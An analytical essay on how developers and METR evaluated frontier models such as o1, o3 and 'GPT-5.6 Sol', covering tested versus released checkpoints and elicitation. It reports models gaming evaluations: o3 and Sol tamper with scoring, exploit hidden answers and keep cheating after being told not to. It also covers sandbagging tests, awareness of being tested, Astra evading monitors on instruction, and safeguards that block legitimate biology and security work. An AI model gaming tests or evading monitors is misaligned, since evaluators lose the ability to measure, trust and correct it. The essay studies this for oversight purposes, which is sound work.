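OpenAI changed its practice quickly. The *o3-mini System Card*, published on 31 January 2025, opened with a list of tested checkpoints. OpenAI had used a near-final checkpoint for red teaming and for two persuasion studies with human raters, and it reported using the final model for all other tests. It again argued that the base model was the same and the later changes were small, but most of the evidence for the risk ratings no longer depended on this argument.

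| Model | Tested in released form or as a launch candidate | Tested only in an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias and languages | All tests behind the risk ratings; external red teaming; METR's tests |
| o3-mini | Most tests behind the risk ratings | External red teaming; two persuasion studies; one coding result |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's automated tests | METR's tests |
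| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI's automated tests | METR's tests |

The coding result was an exception, which OpenAI disclosed beside the result but not in its opening list. A non-final checkpoint of o3-mini solved 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified using OpenAI's internal tools. The launch candidate solved 39% with a public scaffold called Agentless. OpenAI said it raised o3-mini to Medium for autonomy because of its performance on this test, so a score from an unreleased version probably helped raise the rating. Most of the 22-point difference presumably came from the tools, because OpenAI said the two checkpoints differed only slightly.

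In the same card, o1 scored 48% with Agentless, well above o3-mini's launch candidate, yet OpenAI had rated o1 Low for autonomy. OpenAI gave no score for o1 with the internal tools. If those tools had helped o1 as much as they helped o3-mini, o1 might have met the standard that OpenAI applied eight weeks later. A Medium rating would not have blocked o1's release.

OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates for o3 and o4-mini. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* therefore avoids the main fault of the o1 card, because its below-High findings do not rely on automated scores from an earlier version. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received launch candidates, but the METR results in the card came from earlier checkpoints. This weakens METR's work as a check on the released model more than it weakens OpenAI's own findings, which did not depend on METR's estimate.

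OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that earlier checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Repeating automated tests on both could support that claim, but only if the company published the scores for both. With only the final scores, readers can see how the released model performed but cannot judge how far a slow human study, or METR's work, still applies to it.

By 2026, some outside testers kept better records of versions, as SecureBio did for the different configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra.

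### When the tested version is the stronger one

A developer can also test a stronger version than the one it releases. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, when other models solved about 2%. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that this result used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation for each answer. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the public o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates that result to 18 April and notes that both the model and the test had changed since December.

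Epoch suggested several possible causes for the gap, BusinessGhana reported. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and it had tested on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If the newer set contained all the older problems, and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would still have scored only 16% on the older set.

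OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results might differ from those in December. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's. The 25% figure may therefore have been accurate for the setup that produced it, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get. Neither score is a precise measure of mathematical ability, because some of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main tiers in June 2026 and removed five others.

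Tests of o3 give clearer evidence that the tested and released models differed. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In December 2024 it tested a preview of o3, which scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it failed to return seven of 100 answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Even if all seven had been correct, it would have scored only 60%.

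OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview that ARC Prize had tested. The released model had less computing power available, could process images and had been trained further for use in products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 data set, but had not trained the released model on it directly. The fall in scores therefore reflects both less computing power and less training on similar puzzles, and ARC Prize's results don't show how much each contributed.

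For a below-threshold finding, testing a stronger model than the one released is usually the safer error, because the weaker model should fail any dangerous task that the stronger one fails. This reasoning does not hold if the released model is weaker overall but better at something relevant to the threat. For instance, tests of a text-only preview cannot establish what the released o3 can do with a photograph of a laboratory experiment. Using heavy computing in a test also provides some protection against later upgrades. OpenAI was already planning a more powerful version, o3-pro, when Epoch published its result.

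These discrepancies show how much results can vary when two versions of a model, run with different settings, share one name. They are not evidence that OpenAI tested the wrong model for safety, because FrontierMath and ARC-AGI did not determine o3's risk ratings. In a similar case that April, Meta admitted promoting benchmark scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it gave developers.

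A published score can change even when the model does not. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September 2026. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of puzzles, was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. Scores for competing and older models also changed. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours on 3 September, and later to 83%. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final text are normal. That would explain the change to Astra's score, but not why other models' scores kept changing after the post was published.

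## When fuller access still gives no reliable measurement

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI had given METR much better access than it had for o1, GPT-4.5 or o3, but METR still could not say how capable the model was. Sol cheated so often, by exploiting flaws in the tests or breaking their rules, that the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

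### What OpenAI supplied

METR (2026) listed what it had received, and most of the items answer a complaint about an earlier evaluation.

| What METR received | Earlier complaint |
|---|---|
| The final checkpoint | METR had tested only earlier checkpoints of o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 |
| A "railfree" version | Refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
| The model's raw reasoning | METR could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance from o3's outputs alone |
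| A guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold | METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used to train o1 |
| Updated answers to a questionnaire about risk | Tests of a finished model reveal little about what the developer has seen internally |

METR did not define "railfree", but the term presumably means a helpful-only model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio also tested this version, which set a new high score on one of its biology tests.

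With Sol, METR could read the raw reasoning, which was a large improvement. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI had run a METR detection tool over the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and shown METR only 25 examples.

Two earlier complaints, about scaffolding and testing time, remain partly open. METR described Sol's cheating rate in its own simple scaffold but did not say whether it had also run the tasks in Codex, and it did not publish its testing window. A time-horizon measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But even with a different scaffold or an extra week, METR would still have had to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated.

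### Three estimates from one set of runs

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of which human experts have also completed. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

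In some of the runs that METR counted as cheating, Sol obtained information about the answers that the task was supposed to hide. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

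The lowest of the three estimates, 11.3 hours, would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so only the lowest estimate is within the usable range, and its interval extends well beyond 16 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

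The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by as much as 32 months of AI progress. Even at the four-month doubling time some later accounts give, the difference would be 18 months.

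A small invented test shows how this can happen. A model attempts five tasks six times each, and cheats only on the two longest.

| Human time for the task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Fitting the curve to these 30 runs gives a time horizon of about 6 hours if the seven cheating attempts count as failures, 11.5 hours if the tester discards them, and 420 hours if they count as successes. In the last case, the model appears to succeed 83% of the time on the 8-hour and 16-hour tasks, the same rate as on the 2-hour task, so the curve is almost flat and does not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the test.

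Discarding the attempts causes a different problem, because it leaves only two runs of the 16-hour task. The estimate would fall from 11.5 hours to 6.6 if the model had failed both, and rise to about 64 if it had succeeded at both. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of Sol's interval is more than five years of full-time work.

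Time horizons depended heavily on a few tasks even before cheating became common. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original method, points out that only 14 of the method's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that covered most of the progress in 2025. METR has since enlarged the task set.

METR's standard rule is sensible for measuring how often a model completes a task as instructed. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks an ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model has shown, since finding a hidden answer is some evidence of skill at exploiting software but very weak evidence that a model can do weeks of research. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating means assuming that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on similar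 honest attempts. That probably overestimates its success rate if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

### o3's cheating in 2025

METR had already encountered this problem on a smaller scale with o3, detecting cheating in about 1% of its attempts overall but much more often on some tasks. OpenAI reported that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs on one RE-Bench task.

METR later reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 could cheat more easily on RE-Bench because it saw the full scoring code, which perhaps also prompted the idea, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold. A low overall rate can therefore mislead if the model cheats mostly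 on the difficult tasks that determine its time horizon.

Testers also miss some cheating. METR compared two ways of finding it in a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found three cases by looking for suspiciously high scores and four by having another AI model read the transcripts. Two cases were found both ways, for a total of five. If the two methods had missed cases independently, the standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. But both methods are likely to miss subtle cheating, so the total could be higher. METR warned that its counts might be significant underestimates.

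Better instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating in METR's tests. On one task, METR ran the model 20 times with each of several added instructions, including a direct request not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. On another task, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so the cheating was not simply a misunderstanding of the task.

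*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication, had more success. With the original prompt, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a more situational instruction reduced the rate to three in ten. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the experiment covered only one task and an AI model judged which runs involved cheating.

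Cheating rates also vary between sets of tests. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute recorded attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's runs on hacking tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In METR's tests, Sol had the highest rate of any public model it had run in that scaffold. METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether its comparison included that model. METR thought its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks could affect the rate.

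Some of the cheating might therefore disappear with better prompts, which would make it partly an elicitation problem. But METR's usual advice for spurious failures, to fix them or count them as successes, works badly here. Counting the cheating attempts as successes produced the estimate of more than 270 hours. Fixing them means closing each loophole and running the task again, and the model may then find another loophole.

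### Deliberate underperformance and test awareness

When a model cheats, its results can hide how much it could do without cheating. A model could also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts and better tools would not necessarily reveal an ability hidden this way.

There is little evidence that Sol deliberately underperformed. When Apollo Research gave the model an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop. METR had also seen no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but OpenAI cautioned that outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

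A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently than it would in real use. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledged that the lower rate could mean either that Sol noticed tests less often or that its awareness was harder to see. But OpenAI's own monitoring, which looked more broadly for reasoning about how someone would grade, reward or monitor the model, found somewhat more of it in Sol than in GPT-5.5 across a set of tests. OpenAI wrote that testers can treat results affected by such reasoning much like results from a test whose answers the model had already seen.

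Sol's guesses about tests were often wrong. In one of Apollo's assessments of deliberate underperformance, the model completely misunderstood the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes make successful strategic behaviour less likely, but they could still distort a score if they changed the model's behaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, the company would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

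OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had fewer visible faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that the training worked, but Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

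### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that Sol did not meet the higher Critical threshold and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's conclusion does not confirm OpenAI's, because a model could be well above High without reaching Critical. High requires help equivalent to giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer, while Critical requires full automation.

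METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon. Together, these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models in software and research. This is a reasonable argument that Sol could not fully automate research, since that would require a very large jump in ability over models already in use. It would be much weaker support for a finding that Sol was below High, because a modest improvement might be enough to cross that threshold. METR's conclusion also depended partly on the developer's own test results.

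OpenAI introduced new self-improvement tests for GPT-5.6. The models tried to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, write faster code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve existing models within five hours, and solve 72 machine-learning problems. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on several of these tests, but it solved only some of the difficult research bugs and could not reliably carry out a full training plan across different models and goals.

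These results suggest that Sol had important weaknesses as a researcher, but they do not show how far it was from the High threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI gave a numerical threshold for each of its seven biology tests but none in its discussion of the self-improvement tests. It also wrote that the model had helped to "significantly accelerate" its own development work, but gave no figure for that acceleration, which is close to what the High threshold is meant to capture.

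Cheating may have affected OpenAI's results too. In the test of improving existing models, an AI judge scored any run it classified as cheating as zero. This is METR's standard rule, and it has the same drawback for a below-threshold finding. OpenAI did not report how many runs were scored zero for cheating, so readers cannot tell whether the rule affected the result.

OpenAI's summary of METR's work accurately reported the main problem, which was that METR had found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the time horizon robust. The summary linked to METR's full post but gave none of the three estimates, so someone who read only the summary would not know how widely they differed. It also left out METR's statement about the Critical threshold, although it reported the judgement about fully automated research.

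METR has since used other kinds of evidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and stated that it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A model cannot pass such a task by tampering with an automatic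 grader, but it might still mislead a human grader, and human grading takes more time.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's post

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on Sol before publication. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried the same notice. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

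OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This matters for Sol because METR's own measurement had failed and its conclusion relied partly on scores from OpenAI. If those scores had suggested that Sol was close to Critical and had still been confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Deeper access does not necessarily remove this limitation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

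## Whether fuller testing would have changed the findings

A finding can be correct even if the tests behind it were poor, as Stein-Perlman thought was true of Meta's cybersecurity finding.

In October 2024, after a year under its safety framework, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It still thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The details were in an internal report, so outsiders could not check this judgment.

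The best evidence that a finding was wrong would be a later test in which the released model, with better elicitation, crossed the threshold. Without such a test, the margin between the score and the threshold indicates how much better elicitation would have had to raise the score to change the finding. A developer's later decisions are weaker evidence, because the developer may classify a new model differently after changing how much proof it requires.

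### o3 in biology

OpenAI placed o3 below High in all three categories, and biology came closest to High. The table compares o3's results with those OpenAI had published for o1 four months earlier. The hacking scores are based on twelve attempts per challenge.

| Test | o1 | o3 | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 59% | Above 40% | Average 40% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Below 42% | Up to 43% | Median scientist 42%, consensus 54% |
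| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Between 57% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Median expert 57%, 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| Hacking, high-school level | 46% | 89% | Not given |
| Hacking, university level | 13% | 68% | Not given |
| Hacking, professional level | 13% | 59% | Not given |

OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known threats, an ability that almost exactly matches its definition of High. The company did not name a score that would have put o3 over the threshold, so outsiders cannot calculate how far below it the model was. But OpenAI's description implies that the margin was small, so even a modest elicitation gap could have changed the finding.

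OpenAI's next decision supports this. In July 2025, three months after o3, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, yet it scored hardly better than o3 on the automated tests. It did no better on the virology questions. It had the highest score on the faulty protocols, but was still below the median scientist.

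SecureBio found a clearer difference between the agent and o3. The agent did better than o3 on tasks where collecting and analysing several sources helped a lot, and roughly matched it where this helped little. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this comparison exaggerates the agent's advantage.

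A good scaffold can help a model search for sources and combine them. Better elicitation in April might therefore have closed some of the gap between o3 and a system that OpenAI treated as High. But OpenAI had already tested o3 with web browsing, so o3's scores included part of that benefit.

More careful testing also lowered one of o3's scores. A helpful-only version with web access scored 43% on faulty protocols, the only o3 result above the median scientist's. The score fell below 42% when OpenAI did more to remove contamination.

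The biggest change between April and July was in how much proof OpenAI required. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose to be cautious because its earlier models had been close to the High threshold and a series of small gains could carry a model over it. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

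By that standard, OpenAI would probably have treated o3 as High in April on the evidence it already had. So the standard of proof probably affected o3's biology finding more than any missing elicitation did.

Even if the finding was wrong, o3 had some protection from an automated monitor that OpenAI had added, which could block dangerous biological answers. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four of 309 unsafe conversations that testers had spent about a thousand hours producing. The simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those.

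### o3 in cybersecurity and AI research

A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The evidence that o3 could not automate whole attacks is much stronger than the evidence that it could not automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

o3 failed to get through either of OpenAI's simulated networks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. One of them had only two machines, and OpenAI had deliberately made it easy, with a password left in a plain text file. On the larger network, a rough plan helped o3 find the administrator's password, but the model could not work out how to run its own commands on the server. ChatGPT agent got stuck at the same point in July. A modest elicitation gap is unlikely to explain failures this far from the goal. o4-mini came closer on the small network, where it reached every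 intermediate step unaided and failed only at the last one, but that exercise was more like a skills test than an attack on a hardened target.

o3's 59% on the professional challenges leaves more doubt about whether it could find and exploit flaws. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested o3 before release, reported that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Four hard challenges are very few, however. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all four about 20% of the time.

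Later tests gave the finding some support. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI switched to a harder and more recent set of challenges, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower. It also ran o3 on the new set. The original 59% therefore depended partly on older and easier challenges.

OpenAI also found that two newer coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, were below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, which reports the result for GPT-5.2-Codex, describes that model as having significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities. If these findings were right, the one for o3 almost certainly was too. But if OpenAI's tests shared a flaw, all of these findings could be wrong.

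OpenAI's results on AI self-improvement show signs that it under-elicited o3. On PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch, o3 scored 18%, while the older o1 scored about 23%. o3 also reproduced 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI's engineers. o3-mini had scored zero on that test, probably because of trouble with tools. OpenAI based its finding on its models' poor results on more realistic or open-ended tasks.

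METR provides better evidence that o3 was well short of this threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger, revised set of tasks, which raised the estimate of o3's time horizon from 94 minutes to 121, still within the original range of 48 to 165. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, so the increase did not test its earlier prediction that better elicitation would help. When METR ran the old tasks in different software, its estimate for o3 fell to 78 minutes.

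OpenAI estimates that real machine-learning research takes between a month and more than a year. A working month of 160 hours is 80 times as long as two hours. AISI's larger token budgets raised its estimates for hacking about sevenfold, so a similar gap here would still have left o3 far short of a month. This comparison does not settle the question, because a model could help researchers a great deal without completing month-long projects alone. But it makes a mistaken finding much less likely here than in biology.

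### o1's ratings

OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN threats and persuasion, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The framework at the time allowed OpenAI to release Medium models, so only a mistake that hid High capability would have affected the release.

o1 scored 13% on professional cybersecurity challenges but may have been capable of much more. OpenAI credited o3's much higher score to better use of tools and long attempts, and testers can partly make up for a model's weaknesses in both. But o1's score would have had to more than quadruple to match o3's, which OpenAI still considered insufficient for a High rating.

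Extra attempts alone would probably not have changed the findings. When US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1, ten attempts raised its success rate on the public hacking challenges only from 35% to 45%. The institutes cautioned that they had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so larger budgets or different scaffolds might have produced better results.

OpenAI later ran o1 on the two simulated networks it had built for o3. It probably tested a released version of o1, since it used the latest versions of its public models for such comparisons. The model failed on both networks, even with a rough plan. With partial solution code, it could solve the small network but struggled with the large one. This was a new exercise, so it does not show how much a better scaffold would have raised o1's original hacking score. A later version of o1 scored 8 points higher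 on software repair, but the same gain on the professional challenges would have raised o1's score there to only 21%. Fuller testing might have moved o1 from Low to Medium in cybersecurity, but probably not to High.

The biology rating is harder to judge. Biologists compared answers written by human experts with answers from a version of o1 that had no safety training. They preferred the model's answers 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easily someone could carry them out in a laboratory. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

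The argument that a lack of hands-on skills is decisive would apply to any chatbot, so no amount of elicitation could have changed the conclusion. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to help novices, which suggests that it no longer considered that lack decisive.

OpenAI's nuclear and radiological assessment could correct ratings that were too high but not those that were too low, because only ratings of High or above went to further review. Nine experts held 42 conversations with o1 and initially rated four of them High. Other experts reviewed those four and lowered them all to Medium or Low. Having other experts rate a sample of the remaining conversations would have been a better check.

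None of these later results puts o1 or o3 at High, and OpenAI did not reclassify o3 when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The results cover only a few tests of two models, so they don't rule out that some developer has had to withdraw a below-threshold finding. A wrong finding might also go unnoticed, because a developer has little reason to retest a model it has already replaced.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

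In May 2025, two months before OpenAI took a similar step, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had not required them. Anthropic explained that its framework required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it.

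OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent in July. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the uncertainty but argued that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI then applied the same argument to GPT-5's main reasoning model.

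OpenAI applied the approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the stronger claim that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). If the classification was only a precaution, it is weak evidence that the model's predecessors were safely below the threshold. In March 2026, OpenAI first used its safeguards for High cybersecurity capability on a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

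Developers have been slower to apply this approach to AI research. OpenAI found GPT-5.3-Codex and later GPT-5.6 below High for self-improvement. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI R&D-4 threshold, even though it called ruling out that capability level "increasingly difficult". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This gave readers some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

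A precautionary rule changes who bears the consequences of an inconclusive test. When OpenAI tested o3, an inconclusive result could leave a model below High, and the public bore the risk that this classification was wrong. If OpenAI instead treats doubtful cases as High, the company and its users bear the burden of safeguards that may be unnecessary. This gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, since strong evidence that a model lacks the capability would let it remove the safeguards. Anthropic said it might remove safeguards from Opus 4 on such evidence.

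But putting safeguards in place as a precaution can also make a developer less interested in finding out what a model can do, because proof that the model is High would then change little. The dispute becomes whether the model reaches the next threshold, and weak elicitation could undermine a conclusion that it doesn't. Anthropic still had to rule out the need for protections beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4, and OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity.

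### Missed dangers and unnecessary safeguards

Unnecessary safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help with biology that could be used for good or harm, which can include vaccine research. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors redirect suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, although OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and acknowledged this could inconvenience legitimate users.

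These restrictions can also make computer systems less safe. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so blocking a request may stop a defender from fixing a flaw. Programs that give trusted users fuller access reduce this risk.

The release of a pathogen is irreversible, unlike a safeguard, which a developer can relax when better evidence arrives. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and said the delay had let its staff improve their elicitation, which suggests that some improvements in testing take little time.

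A simple calculation shows when better testing would change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*. Suppose the harm prevented is 50 times the cost, so safeguards are justified when *p* is above 2%. The table gives *p* after a model fails weak tests, which reveal the capability 30% of the time when it is present, or thorough tests, which reveal it 90% of the time.

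| Probability before testing | After failing weak tests | After failing thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why fuller testing matters more for some findings than for others. At 50%, the developer should use safeguards even if the model does poorly on thorough tests, and at 1% it can do without them even if the tests were weak. The quality of the tests changes the decision only at 5%. o3 in biology was probably closest to the 50% case, because OpenAI already thought its models were nearly High, while o1 in cybersecurity was closer to the 1% case. Fuller testing would have been most useful for o3's ability to find and exploit software flaws, where a score of 59% left real doubt.

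## What frameworks, codes and access agreements now require

OpenAI tested o1 and o3 under its own frameworks, which no regulator could enforce. Two sets of legal rules have since taken effect. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

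The California act leaves most of the detail to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose, and is also the company's public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. A developer that promised in such a framework to test specially trained versions of its models, as Steven Adler wanted OpenAI to do, could now be penalized for breaking the promise. The prospect of a penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

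### How hard testers must push a model

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" methods, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computing per answer, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and must test the model with the kinds of tools its users will have. The chapter also calls for engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores, which METR would class as spurious failures. It requires "adequate" computing and staff without giving amounts, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a test met the standard.

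The chapter also requires developers to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called its scores for o1 and o3 lower bounds but did not estimate how far better elicitation might raise them. Under the code, it would have had to argue that the models were far enough below the threshold to allow for such a rise. That would have been hard for o3 in biology, where OpenAI thought its models were close to the High threshold. But the code leaves developers to define their own risk levels and does not set the size of the margin.

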